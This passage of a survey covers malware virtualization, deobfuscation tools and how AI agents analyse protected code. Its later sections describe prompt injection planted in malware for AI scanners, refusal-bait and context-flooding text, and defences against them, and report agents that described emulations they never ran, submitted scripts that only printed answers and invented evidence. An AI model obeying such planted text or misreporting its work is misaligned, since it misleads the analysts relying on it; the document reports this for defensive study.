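| VMHunt, with anchors | 237 of 237 | 138 of 138 |

VMHunt could simplify every instruction when anchors marked the relevant code. Without anchors, VMProtect's disguises always kept it from finding that code, and Code Virtualizer's decoys usually did. Malware doesn't come with anchors, so the last row shows what the tool could do if somebody had already located the relevant code.

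Machine learning may help with this step. An, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to label the interpreter's parts, with up to 99.8% accuracy (*Towards LLM-Based Analysis of Virtualization-Obfuscated Code Through Automated Data Generation*). They trained and tested it only on programs protected with Tigress, an obfuscator that researchers often use, so the result may not carry over to commercial products.

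### Stronger handlers and hidden metadata

People who design protections have studied these attacks too. All four researchers who built Syntia also worked on *Loki* (2022), an obfuscator that uses mixed Boolean-arithmetic to disguise what its handlers calculate. An analyst may find a handler and know when it runs but still be unable to tell what it does. Sudhir and colleagues left Loki out of their tests because their tool doesn't simplify such arithmetic, so the tests don't show how well Loki would resist it.

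*XuanJia* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) addresses a leak outside the bytecode. When a program reports an error, Windows consults tables that describe how to clean up after each function. VMProtect and Code Virtualizer leave these tables readable so that programs don't crash, but a disassembler can use them to reconstruct part of a function's structure. XuanJia gives Windows harmless substitutes and keeps the real tables encrypted inside the virtual machine.

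The disassembler IDA Pro could reconstruct the error-handling structure of programs protected with VMProtect but not of those protected with XuanJia. This result is little evidence of how well XuanJia's bytecode would resist analysis, because Zou and colleagues didn't test XuanJia against tools that undo virtualization, and its instruction translation is simple, without the duplicated and disguised handlers of commercial products.

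### Recovering every path without solving for inputs

Sudhir and colleagues' tool, Pushan, works without a recorded run or an input that reaches the hidden code. It builds on Kinder's idea, from *Towards Static Analysis of Virtualization-Obfuscated Binaries* (2012), of tracking the position in the bytecode as well as in the interpreter. Kinder had demonstrated this only on a toy program.

In the date program, the handler for byte 4c runs at position 2 to push the stored date, and would run again later to push the address of a message. An ordinary control-flow graph shows this handler as one box with many arrows. Pushan draws a separate box for each bytecode position where the handler runs, which reveals the order of the original program.

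Pushan emulates the protected function from its entry point, treating inputs as unknowns. It visits each combination of code address and bytecode position only once per round. At a jump, it calculates the possible destinations but doesn't check whether any real input leads to them. In the date program, the comparison could give 0 or 1, so Pushan follows both branches. It also follows both branches in the hash program, so it reaches the code that prints "Correct!" without having to find the right number.

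If a loop's counter starts at zero and the loop ends at ten, the exit looks impossible on the first visit. When the program returns to the start of the loop with a different count, Pushan replaces the count with an unknown, explores the function again, and finds the exit. It then simplifies the graph. Because the bytecode never changes, Pushan can work out the interpreter's fetch and decode steps in advance and delete them. A modified decompiler turns what remains into C.

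Sudhir and colleagues tested Pushan on 1,000 functions protected with Tigress. It produced C code for 988 of them, and for 982 the recovered graph had the same shape as the original. For 956, the recovered code also gave the right output for all 100 test inputs. Salwan and colleagues' tool finished only 647 of the 1,000 within three days. Of those 647, it recovered the exact graph for 68, and Pushan did so for 643.

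The researchers also protected 14 functions, some of them from real malware, once with VMProtect and once with Themida. Pushan recovered the exact graph in 17 of the 28 cases, and its least accurate graph was 47% similar to the original. One function from the Netsky worm grew from 150 instructions to 162,140 under VMProtect and 679,448 under Themida. Pushan's graphs of both versions were 96% similar to the original, compared with 33% and 19% for the graphs that Yadegari and colleagues released.

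Pushan's last test was a file protected with VMProtect that had been on VirusTotal since 2018. Of 72 antivirus engines, 28 flagged it as malicious. The readable part of the program used a virtualized function to decrypt a script, but that function could also have hidden malicious code. After 85 minutes, Pushan produced 476 lines of C, which contained only calculations in two loops. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 shortened the code to about 30 lines, which the researchers used to extract the script. The script modified a commercial disk utility, apparently to bypass its licence check, so they concluded that the file was a software crack and not inherently malicious.

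### Where the tools of 2026 stop

These tests favoured Pushan in several ways. Sudhir and colleagues switched off every protection except virtualization in VMProtect and Themida, and Pushan assumes the file is already unpacked. They used VMProtect 3.5.0 because compliance rules kept them from buying a newer version. Pushan can find the virtual program counter by itself in the three products tested, but the researchers had to point it out in five puzzle programs with custom virtual machines. Pushan then handled all five.

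A correct graph can still be tedious to read. The Tigress functions averaged about 190 lines of source code before protection and about 700 after Pushan recovered them. Because Pushan doesn't simplify mixed Boolean-arithmetic, an analyst may see when a calculation happens without understanding it. Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that a protector could add misleading jumps that make Pushan replace real constants with unknowns, which could make branches disappear or create false ones.

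Pushan is also slow. It averaged about five and a half hours per Tigress function and took about ten hours for one function protected with Themida. Much of this time goes into solving disguised expressions, so a specialized simplifier could speed it up.

Kim, Lee and Cho (2026), in *A Core-Structure-Based Automated Deobfuscation Tool for Commercial Virtualization Obfuscation Analysis*, present VMPredator, a tool that returns to analyzing recorded runs. It identifies handlers by the results they store, so it doesn't need the virtual machine to have a central loop. It calculated the right final values for 1,048 of 1,051 programs that had 20 instructions each and were protected with VMProtect 3.5.1. But its descriptions of those 20 instructions averaged 2,461 lines, and Kim and colleagues leave recovering the control flow of branching programs to future work.

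For Themida, IDontCode and naci describe a method that, like Pushan, works without a recorded run. Their tool translates the interpreter's machine code into a notation that is easy to simplify, simplifies it until it can determine where the next jump goes, and continues from there. Only its handling of virtual branches, calls and exits is specific to Themida, so it works across many versions. It can also put the recovered code back into the program as machine code close to the original.

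Back.engineering expects the method to work on VMProtect and several other products after minor changes, but doesn't report a success rate on a set of test programs. The laboratory has also worked on real Themida-protected files, including one that runs while a computer starts up. It only partially deobfuscated these files but recovered several critical functions, according to back.engineering's *Themida*.

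### A virtual machine inside another one

Wslink is a malicious program that runs as a server, loads other code, and uses virtualization to protect its own code. The security company ESET found that Wslink's interpreter was itself virtualized, so analysts had to get through one virtual machine to reach the next. Nothing in the samples clearly linked the protection to a known product.

The inner machine had more than 1,000 virtual instructions. Many did the same job but decoded their operands with different keys. ESET's researchers analyzed the first few by hand. The fourth contained a conditional branch and several calculations, but it only moved a value from the stack into a virtual register.

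Once the researchers knew which registers held the decoding keys, they wrote a script that used symbolic execution to simplify most of the other instructions. Those with complicated loops still needed individual attention. They recovered parts of the program this way but didn't finish, because they found a Wslink sample without the protection. As with evasive malware, another file from the same family was easier to read.

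### How often is virtualization switched on?

ESET's case may not be typical. Li and colleagues analysed 13,512 reports from malware analysis services and found that almost 99% of virtualized samples used commercial products. They knew of only one exception, the FinFisher spyware, whose custom virtual machine had 34 handlers and was easier to undo than the commercial ones. The 99% figure doesn't show how much malware is virtualized.

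An analyst who identifies the protection product also learns little about which of its features the malware author used. ANY.RUN's *Analyzing Malware Protected with Themida and VMprotect* (2024) examines six samples from five malware families, and none of the samples used virtualization. The company's analysts let each program run until it had unpacked itself and then saved its memory. The code was mostly readable, and only two samples hid the address of the attacker's server. The analysts first had to get past a debugger check in one sample, and another had flattened control flow.

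Six samples chosen by a company that sells a sandbox can't establish how common this is. An answer to *How common are virtualized packers in the wild* on Reverse Engineering Stack Exchange also states that malware rarely uses virtualization, and rarely in a useful way, but gives no figures. For example, some malware authors virtualize only the unpacking code, so an analyst can ignore the virtual machine, let the program unpack itself and read the result.

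Virtualized code runs slowly, which is one reason to use virtualization sparingly. In Zou and colleagues' tests, VMProtect's basic virtualization made a program that performs AES encryption about 7,200 times slower. If ransomware ran its encryption this way, a job that normally takes one second would take two hours, and the victim might notice before much damage was done. But an author can still protect a few important decisions. The date program makes its comparison only once, so even at that slowdown the delay would be too short to notice.

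## How well do AI agents read hostile code, and how do malware authors respond?

ESET's researchers worked through Wslink's first virtual instructions by hand before they could automate the analysis with a script. An AI agent, a language model that plans steps and operates analysis tools by itself, can now do some of this manual work.

The best agents of 2026 understand small, unprotected programs about as well as skilled people do, and finish several times faster. A single well-known protection often adds to their work without stopping them. Heavier combinations have stopped them, and so have protections designed to resist agents, at least when the agent could read the program but not run it. Some malware authors have started planting text for AI analysts to read, with mixed success.

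### How an agent uses a disassembler

A language model only takes in and produces text, so it needs another program, called a harness, to connect it to the tools. The harness gives the model a description of the task and a list of available tools. The model responds with a request, such as one to decompile the function at a certain address. The harness passes the request to the disassembler and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model writes its report.

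With the date program, an agent might start by listing the text strings in the file. "Today is the day." looks relevant, so it finds the code that uses that string and decompiles the function around it. Then, as a human reader would, it can open the function that returns the date and convert the stored number to decimal.

Everything the model reads and writes during this process has to fit in its context window, which is measured in tokens, or short pieces of text. The date program would take up almost none of it, but a large program can fill it.

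### Small programs without protection

In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) connected nine models to the disassembler IDA Pro and gave them two small programs to explain, one that used a custom network protocol and one that managed encrypted files. The models could read the code but not run it. For each program, the researchers counted how many of seven important facts each model's report got right, averaged over five runs.

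The study compared the models with 48 people who had analysed the same programs for an earlier study. The reference group for each program was the ten people who earned the most points relative to the time they took.

| | Protocol program | File manager |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
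| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The researchers ruled out that GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 or Kimi K3 was more than one point worse than the top people on either program. The three models took about 11 minutes per program, while the top people averaged 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other.

The other six models did much worse. In 12 of the 17 runs that scored zero, the model submitted a full report after making at most two useful requests to the disassembler.

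The test was narrow because it used only two small programs. Their source code was public before some of the models were trained, so Doria and colleagues could not rule out that the training data included it. The researchers also don't describe either program as obfuscated, so the results mostly measure how well agents read ordinary code.

The strongest agents moved through the code differently from people. On the protocol program, about 86% of the function views in a typical top analyst's session were return visits, compared with 8% in a typical agent's. The agents jumped around the program, read most of it once, and probably relied on their context windows to keep track of what they had found.

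This works only if the code fits in the model's context window. Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 real programs and measured how many would overflow a window of one million tokens. The share ranged from 1.9% of Linux system programs to 39.1% of Windows applications, and disassembled code took up about twice as much space as decompiled code. But an agent doesn't have to load a whole program. In the two small tasks, the models with the largest windows never used more than 6% of the available space.

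The researchers had filtered out packers and similar wrappers that hide a program's real code, and protected programs can be far larger. Even at two tokens per instruction, the Themida-protected Netsky function from Pushan's tests alone would overflow the context window.

Newer models are stronger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as state of the art in cybersecurity. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 88.0% of the tasks in SRE-Bench on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. SRE-Bench measures how well a model can work out a program's logic without the source code. That description could apply to unprotected programs as well as protected ones, so the score alone doesn't show how well Astra handles obfuscation.

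### Which protections stop an agent?

Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* describes a more direct test of protected code from April 2026. The researchers wrote a small program that scrambles an eight-character password and compares the result with a stored value. They compiled 22 versions of it, 21 of them protected with the obfuscator Tigress, and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to recover the password by static analysis. These are some of the results:

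| Protection | Password found? | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | $0.43 | 2 minutes |
| Disguised arithmetic | Yes | $0.47 | 2 minutes |
| Flattening | Yes | $1.27 | 7 minutes |
| Flattening and disguised arithmetic | Yes | $1.47 | 8 minutes |
| Virtualization | Yes | $6.00 | 25 minutes |
| Machine code generated at run time | No | $5.90 | 32 minutes |
| Flattening, disguised arithmetic and disguised constants | No | $3 or more | Stopped early |
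| Two nested virtual machines | No | $6 or more | Stopped early |

Excluding two runs that hung for technical reasons, Claude defeated four of six single protections, three of six pairs, and none of the seven heavier combinations. Some failures were partial. With two nested virtual machines, for example, it recovered the first machine's handlers and bytecode but used most of its budget doing so. Another copy of Claude supervised the runs and stopped any that seemed stuck, so a few might have succeeded with more time or a hint.

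The researchers then switched on Tigress's most aggressive options for six of the protected versions Claude had solved. Claude solved all six again. Most cost about the same as before or up to twice as much, but the version combining flattening with disguised arithmetic went from $1.47 to $6.60 and from 8 minutes to 35. Elastic Security Labs suggests this is because flattening makes functions enormous, whereas the handlers in Tigress's virtual machines stay small and easy to read.

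The researchers report only one run per version and setting, so small differences in cost are weak evidence. The virtualized program even cost less to solve after they strengthened its protection.

Claude, a general-purpose model, got through virtualization in 25 minutes, which is striking given that Pushan took hours on an average Tigress function. But Claude only had to find one password in a tiny program, while Pushan had to reconstruct all the paths through each function. Six dollars is little to spend on an important sample, but spending it on every new malicious program would cost about $2.4 million a day.

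Agents can do more if they can run the program and use a debugger. In *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues gave three agents 24 puzzles from 2025 hacking competitions. Each puzzle hides a secret string or checks whether the player has found it. With up to three attempts at each puzzle, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro solved 19, Claude Code 15 and Codex CLI 14. All three were the versions available in December 2025.

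Packing and simple debugger checks often failed to stop AI agents. The agents saved the unpacked code from memory, or changed the program so that it no longer quit when it detected a debugger. None of them solved a puzzle that was hard to debug, but no human team had solved it during the competition either.

Complicated control flow caused a different failure. The agents often tried symbolic execution, ran into too many paths, and kept trying it anyway. On one such puzzle, only ChatGPT-5.2 Pro succeeded, after more than four hours.

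Decoys also misled agents. In one puzzle, the decompiled code appeared to call a function that never runs, and several agents solved this decoy instead of the real check. Claude Code failed the puzzle with a decompiler but solved it in 11 minutes without one. Overall, removing the decompiler made little difference: Claude Code solved two more puzzles without it, and Codex CLI solved the same number either way. A protection that only confuses decompilers may therefore do little to stop agents.

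### Going around the protection

Quarkslab, a security company that works on software protection, ran experiments in 2026 with agents that could emulate the code. The agents had to recover hidden strings from programs protected with control-flow flattening, opaque predicates and disguised arithmetic. Most sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, and later ones used Opus 5.

The agents took nearly the same approach every time. They found the encrypted strings and the routine that decrypts them, then copied that routine into a script or ran it in an emulator. Recovering the strings from protected code took about 45 minutes on average. Quarkslab reports that the agents bypassed every protection and that it never saw an agent defeat one.

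This is consistent with Elastic's results. Elastic's agent had to work through the obfuscation because it could only use static analysis, while Quarkslab's agents had an easier route. Quarkslab also describes a session that came close to deobfuscation, in which the agent copied a disguised formula into Python and found that the result didn't depend on the input.

Going around a protection is a sensible way to read malware, as analysts do when they let packed code unpack itself. But it doesn't reveal everything about the code. If the date program encrypted its messages, an agent could run the decryption routine and recover both without learning that one appears only on 1 March 2027.

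More seriously, the agents' reports were unreliable. In one session, the researchers accidentally left a list of the hidden strings in the agent's workspace. The agent found the list and returned the right strings, along with a fluent account of an emulation it had never run. In other sessions, it delivered scripts that supposedly extracted a string but simply printed it. Quarkslab found that the reports sounded equally confident whether or not the agents had done the work they described.

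The agents could also settle on a wrong explanation. Quarkslab had added checks for debuggers and emulators to one of its harmless test programs. In several sessions, the agent took these checks as signs of spyware and sometimes made up evidence to support that conclusion.

Mistakes like these are easier to catch in a puzzle than in malware. A puzzle has one right answer, and the agent can often check its answer by entering it into the program. A new malware sample has no known answer to compare against, so an analyst has to verify the agent's claims in other ways, such as checking the code each one relies on.

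### Tests on malware

Few studies have measured how well language models read protected malware. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) presents a benchmark of more than two million obfuscated programs made from 2,092 solutions to programming exercises. The models had no tools and had to rewrite decompiled code in a clearer form.

Models trained to reason step by step performed best as the obfuscation became heavier. At the heaviest level, DeepSeek-R1 preserved 62.89% of the code's meaning, compared with 58.30% for a model that other researchers had trained specifically for deobfuscation. On malicious programs, the reasoning models reduced the code's complexity by nearly 60%, and the specially trained model best preserved the code's meaning.

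These percentages are similarity scores that combine numerical summaries of the code with a comparison of its symbols, so they don't mean that 63% of the programs worked correctly afterwards. A rewritten date program with the wrong date might score very well. The benchmark also used models such as GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, which are much older than those in the other tests.

In 2025, Microsoft tested an agent called Project Ire on nearly 4,000 files that the company's other automated systems had not been able to classify. Almost nine in ten of the files it flagged were malicious, but it caught only about a quarter of the malicious files. On a public set of Windows drivers, it caught 83% of the malicious ones. The 4,000 files were unusually difficult because easier ones had already been classified, and models have improved greatly since then. Still, the difference between the two results shows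 how much the choice of samples can affect a success rate.

### Protections built to defeat agents

The same model that reads protected code can help someone write it. During the week-long project in April, Elastic Security Labs also used Claude Opus 4.6 to create three protections against itself. The researchers had Claude write a version of a protection, gave the protected program to a fresh copy of Claude, and read that copy's reasoning to see how it had got past the protection. They then had the weakness fixed and tried again.

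The first protection wrapped the password program in 100,000 layers of encryption, each supplying part of the key to the next. A computer can run through them all in about 55 milliseconds. Claude could not run the program. It worked out the scheme and tried to reproduce it in Python, but reached the $10 spending limit after 56 minutes. An agent with a sandbox could let the program unpack itself, so the researchers don't expect this advantage to last.

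The second protection hid the password program inside an altered copy of an open-source encryption library. The visible part of the program did encrypt text, which gave Claude a plausible answer to report. Claude still found the hidden code in the early versions. By the seventh version, it noticed only that something was odd, even though the researchers had told it to look for a hidden program. Without that hint, it noticed nothing. The researchers doubted that this protection would last five minutes against a skilled person.

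The third split the password check into 20 pieces and scattered them among 3,000 similar functions. Claude solved the first version in under 12 minutes for $2.56, using a single search to find the order in which the functions ran. The second version varied the code so that this search no longer worked, and added functions that ran but did nothing useful. Claude failed after about 46 minutes and $8.83.

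Two of the three protections therefore made the agent do an enormous amount of work, and the third gave it a reason to stop early. People have similar weaknesses, but an agent's context window and spending limit make it easier to exhaust, at least in a laboratory where the protection's author can watch the agent fail.

Quarkslab proposes a defence against agents that run code. The protected program would combine many small signals about its surroundings into the key that decrypts its secret. In an emulator, the key would be wrong, and the program would return a believable but false result instead of crashing. This is a variation on environmental keys, so malware that used it could also fail on some intended victims' machines. Quarkslab describes it as a design goal and doesn't report a test.

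### Text written for AI analysts

Some malware authors try to influence the model by placing text in the file, a technique called prompt injection. When an agent examines a file, the model receives both the analyst's instructions and the file's contents as text, so it may follow anything in the file that looks like an instruction.

The planted text usually sits in a comment or an unused string, so it doesn't affect how the malware runs. In June 2025, Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) described a sample that looked like a prototype, and its planted text failed to influence some of the models the researchers tried. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), from the security group Cisco Talos, traces the technique through 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest was a simple script with a two-line comment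 that described it as harmless. That comment was later copied word for word into nine unrelated scripts from at least four sources.

Other malware authors try to make the model stop working. ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. The script contained a request for dangerous information, apparently so that an AI scanner would refuse to process the file before reaching the malicious code. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) reports a similar attempt in spyware that placed text about nuclear and biological weapons before its working code. A malicious JavaScript package repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times, probably to fill the model's context window.

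Adding text takes almost no effort, but the results are inconsistent. In Cisco Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Elastic's researchers hid similar text in some of their test programs, and none of it worked on Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* reports that false claims of safety in short pieces of code were largely counterproductive in early tests.

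A 35% success rate would matter a great deal if a defender relied on one model alone to judge every file. If the defender used three models and each failed independently at that rate, all three would fail on about 4% of files. Real models may share weaknesses, so the true figure could be higher. ESET recommends checking one model's output against other models and methods, and treating a refusal or a missing answer as a reason to investigate further.

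Fetterman argues that this technique is always detectable because the text has to be readable to work. A person who sees a comment addressed to AI tools will become suspicious, and defenders can search for such comments. But automatic filters miss some of them. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) cites experiments in which filters caught all 20 attacks in lists of strings but only 15 of 24 altered functions in decompiled code. A classifier missed 13 of 20 when the attackers adapted their text to it.

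### Keeping a program's text from giving orders

Santos-Grueiro also tested defences that work even when the filter misses the text and the text misleads the model. The experiment used 20 harmless programs and two models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, for 40 combinations. Each program had a clean version and one with planted text that called for an unsafe action.

When the planted text appeared alongside the analyst's instructions, the models proposed the unsafe action in 35 of 40 cases. They never proposed it for the clean versions. Marking everything from the program as data reduced the number to 15. A separate check outside the model then compared each proposed action with what the analyst had authorised. It blocked all 15 unsafe actions and allowed all 40 matching requests from the analyst.

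This protects the analyst's tools, but the model can still reach a false conclusion. Suppose the author of the date program adds an unused string that names a password-stealing feature. A string extractor lists it, a decompiler shows it in the code, and an automatic summary mentions it. A model may treat these as three pieces of evidence that the program steals passwords, although all three come from the same string.

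One of the tested checks required only that a claim have enough supporting records, and it accepted 23 of 40 false claims of this kind. A stricter check traced each record to its origin and counted records with the same origin once. It accepted all 40 true claims and none of the false ones. In another test, with real output from the analysis tools Ghidra, r2pipe and angr, the simple check accepted all 32 false claims and the stricter one rejected them all.

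How often planted text works depends on the setup. In a larger study of four models, also by Santos-Grueiro, the planted conclusion or action appeared in only 38 of 480 unprotected cases, or about 8%. When the planted text reached the models through the three real tools, they followed it in none of 32 sessions. All the programs were artificial, so these rates don't describe malware in circulation. The stricter check also needs a reliable record of where each piece of evidence came from, and even with that record, the rest of the model's analysis can be wrong.

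### Malware that models write or rewrite

Malware can also use a language model while it runs. Expert Insights' *New AI-Enabled Malware Adapts Its Behavior Mid-Attack* summarizes a report by Google's threat researchers on five kinds of malware with AI features. According to Google, malware can use models to generate scripts on demand or to obfuscate its own code. This resembles polymorphism, but the program needn't carry its own rewriting engine.

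One of the five, PromptSteal, uses an online model to generate short Windows commands. Assured (2025) reports that APT28, the group behind X-Tunnel, used it against Ukraine in June 2025. An analyst can read the prompt stored in the file, but the model might generate different commands for each victim. For the attacker, using a model this way has the same advantages and drawbacks as keeping the payload on a server, except that the model's operator can also cut off access.

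These early examples were not good at evading detection. *5 AI-developed malware families analyzed by Google fail to work* (2025) calls the whole group broken and easy to detect. Calling them all broken goes too far if APT28 was already using PromptSteal in an attack, but working malware can still be easy to detect.

AI-linked malware also seems to be much more common in researchers' collections than on victims' computers. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 had appeared on the computers of people or organizations protected by Palo Alto Networks, the security company that owns Unit 42. Most of the others were demonstrations, security tests or ordinary malware with an AI product's name attached. The company's products detected all 12 with the same methods they use to catch other malware.

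The endpoint records behind this count end in June 2025, more than a year before the report came out, so they can't show how common such malware was in 2026. The count also used a very broad definition. The most widespread of the 12 samples, which reached more than 50 organisations, was a fake recipe application that used AI mainly as a lure.

Most of the 12 were versions of the ransomware FunkSec. Several researchers believe its developers used a language model to write part of it. Unit 42 cites seven builds in six days as a sign of AI assistance, although a programmer could also compile seven versions in that time without AI.

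More recently, Sophos analysts tagged 86 incidents between July 2025 and June 2026 for AI involvement. On review, the company confirmed that attackers had used AI in 34 of them. These figures are for incidents rather than malware samples, so they don't show whether the share of AI-written malware is growing.

Sophos has also found attackers using AI to develop and test evasion methods, much as Elastic's researchers did. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) describes a framework that produced custom Windows programs with encryption and evasion features and had nearly 80 modules for testing them. Its operators wanted to evade the security software on victims' computers, which is easier than making a program unreadable to an analyst who already has the file.

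## What does reading cost each side, and what do defenders do instead?

Protecting a program usually takes much less effort than reading it. An author can buy basic protection for tens of dollars, while an analyst may need most of a day to get through it. A tool that works on thousands of samples can reverse this advantage until the author makes a change that breaks the tool. Defenders read only a tiny share of the files they receive. They compare the rest with known files, watch what programs do, or refuse to run anything that nobody has vouched for.

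### An analyst's week

According to Kaspersky's *The number of the year*, the company's systems detected an average of 500,000 malicious files a day between November 2024 and October 2025, 7% more than a year earlier. AV-TEST's *Malware* lists more than 450,000 a day, including programs that are unwanted but not necessarily malicious. The AV-TEST figure is only a rough guide, since the company was already publishing it in July 2022.

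Most of the analysts studied by Yong Wong and colleagues (2021) examined 5 to 20 samples a week, or two to eight hours per sample if they did nothing else in a 40-hour week. The true figure is probably lower, because few analysts spend all their time on samples. *What do malware analysts want from academia?* (Botacin, 2024) surveyed 21 professionals, only three of whom analysed malware full-time.

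Analysis time also varies with how heavily the malware is obfuscated and how many modules it has. TechTarget's *Understanding malware analysis and its challenges* warns that people who underestimate the time needed can set goals that leave analysts working 16-hour days. AI agents can already shorten the work on small, unprotected programs.

Protected samples take skill, which analysts mostly acquire on the job. Of Botacin's 21 respondents, 19 had learned malware analysis at work or taught themselves, and they had 8.7 years of experience on average. They still reported trouble with a large share of their samples:

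| Task | Samples where skill falls short | Samples where time falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Unpacking | 32% | 26% |
| Finding triggers | 45% | 56% |
| Deobfuscation | 23% | 26% |

These are averages of estimates that ranged from 0% to 97%, so small differences mean little. But it makes sense that triggers take the most time. Once analysts understand a packer, they can write a script to undo it, whereas each sample tends to have different triggers.

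None of the analysts had fully automated their work, and ten described it as mostly manual. One told Botacin, "I like automation, but I don't trust it", and rechecked everything.

### What researchers study and what analysts find hard

Researchers don't always work on the problems that trouble analysts most. In *Comparing Malware Evasion Theory with Practice*, Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2024) reviewed 45 papers from leading conferences that proposed countermeasures for Windows malware. They also interviewed 24 analysts from 15 companies, asking which kind of anti-analysis was the most challenging.

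| Kind of anti-analysis | Papers that address it | Analysts who find it hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | 42.2% | 37.5% |
| Sandbox evasion | 42.2% | 8.3% |
| Debugger evasion | 15.5% | 12.5% |
| Misleading the disassembler | 4.4% | 25% |

Some papers address more than one kind, and these four answers cover 20 of the 24 analysts.

Sandbox evasion bothers these analysts so little because they can usually get past it with a debugger. Fifteen of them described much the same routine, in which they run the sample until it quits, find the check responsible and change a value to bypass it. This gets tedious if there are many checks, so five analysts sometimes start the program at the function they care about and supply its inputs themselves. Guessing can also be faster than reading. One analyst would rather try a new setting in a two-minute run than spend another two hours on the code.

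The researchers call for more work on malware that misleads disassemblers. Analysts told them that programs written in Go, Rust and Delphi cause similar trouble, even if the malware's author didn't intend it, and that few tools can help.

However, counting papers is a crude way to measure research. The review left out measurement studies, such as the disassembler tests by Pang and colleagues, and one good tool can matter more than ten papers. Work on sandbox evasion may also be more useful than the interviews suggest, because most sandboxes run without an expert to bypass the malware's checks.

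Obfuscation is more puzzling, because analysts still find it the hardest even though researchers have studied it heavily. Yong Wong and colleagues suspect that something keeps the published tools from being adopted in practice. Four of the analysts used angr, a free tool for symbolic execution, but one interviewee found it had very limited uses in malware analysis.

### What protection costs the author

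In a report covering the decade up to mid-2020, the security company Positive Technologies looked at malware sold on the dark web. Malware with built-in sandbox evasion started at $30, and extra protection against sandboxes and antivirus products cost $20. The complete package for Smoke Loader, which checks for virtual machines, cost $1,650. These prices are old, and the sellers may have exaggerated what their products could do.

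Protection can also slow a program down or break it. VMProtect made AES encryption thousands of times slower, although a simple packer mostly just delays the start. Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020), in *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, ran nine widely used packers on 50,724 Windows programs, and no packer could process them all. One failed on most programs with a graphical interface, and another sometimes produced empty files. Of the files the researchers managed to pack, 94.56% still behaved like the originals. A malware author would probably have less trouble, since about nine in ten of these programs were already packed before the experiment, and an author can test the result before releasing it.

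A sandbox check can also make malware skip real victims. Suppose malware reaches 10,000 computers and earns its author one dollar from each. If a $20 evasion feature mistakes 2% of them for sandboxes, the author loses another $200. The feature is worth buying only if avoiding sandboxes brings in more than $220, for example by keeping the malware undetected for a few more days.

Many attackers manage without elaborate evasion. Kaspersky (2026) examined 5 million logs of data that password-stealing malware took from victims. About 35% of the malicious files ran from a temporary folder, which suggests that victims opened them straight after downloading them. Only 32% of the attacks used techniques typical of more advanced malware, such as hiding inside a legitimate process. However, Kaspersky inferred this from where each file was stored, which doesn't show whether the file was packed.

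### Forty years of malware source code

An analyst's work also depends on how much code there is to read. *The MalSource Dataset* (Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero, 2018) measured the source code of 456 malware samples written between 1975 and 2016. Until the mid-1990s, viruses rarely had more than 1,000 lines. Zeus had 61,752 lines in 2007, more than the security program Snort, and SpyNet had 179,682 in 2014.

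The researchers fitted a trend of 11% growth a year to all the samples, which makes code about 2.8 times longer after ten years. Tenfold growth would take about 26% a year. The researchers describe the growth as nearly an order of magnitude per decade, but that describes the largest programs, which grew at least that fast, rather than the overall trend.

To estimate the work involved, they used a standard formula from software engineering. With its usual values for small, experienced teams, it is:

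effort in person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines)^1.05

The formula puts a 1,000-line virus at 2.4 person-months and Zeus at about 182, or ten people working for a year and a half. It uses only the length of the code, so its estimates grow almost in proportion to length and aren't separate evidence that malware takes more work. It also counts copied code as new. The longest piece of code that Calleja and colleagues found in more than one sample was a 22,709-line packing program stored as a list of numbers. The formula would put it at 64 person-months, although a malware writer could paste it in within seconds.

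A program can grow longer without its individual functions becoming more complicated. Cyclomatic complexity measures the number of independent paths through a function. For a single function, it is the number of arrows in the control-flow graph, minus the number of boxes, plus two. The date program has four of each, so it scores 2. Most malware samples averaged between 3 and 8 per function, about the same as ordinary open-source software. This result covers only the 144 samples that contained no assembly code. It suggests that, before any obfuscation, an analyst has more functions to read in a modern sample, but they are no harder to read.

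Even the growth in length overstates the analyst's task. Many of the later, larger projects include the software for the attacker's server, which isn't in the file that reaches a victim. The collection also contains 318 viruses, mostly from earlier years, so part of the growth reflects a shift to other kinds of malware. Some newer programs were still short, such as Dexter, which targeted shops' payment terminals in 2012 and had 2,701 lines. However, the collection has few sophisticated samples from targeted attacks, which might be larger.

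### One tool for 2,000 samples

Analysts, like malware authors, save work by reusing code. Suppose 2,000 samples use the same packer and each takes four hours to unpack by hand, or 8,000 hours in total. An analyst could instead spend 80 hours writing a tool that unpacks a sample in seconds. Writing the tool takes as long as unpacking 20 samples by hand, and spread over all 2,000, it takes 2.4 minutes of the analyst's time per sample.

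Now suppose the author can break the tool with a small change to the packer, and the analyst needs eight hours to repair it after each change. The analyst then spends (80 + 8 × the number of changes) ÷ 2,000 hours per sample.

| Changes to the packer | Analyst's total time | Time per sample |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 hours | 2.4 minutes |
| 10 | 160 hours | 4.8 minutes |
| 100 | 880 hours | 26 minutes |
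| 1,000 | 8,080 hours | just over 4 hours |

With 1,000 changes, each version of the packer appears in only two samples, and the tool no longer saves any time. If a change takes the author ten minutes, repairing the tool takes the analyst 48 times as long. The author may not have to make the changes by hand, since a server can generate them.

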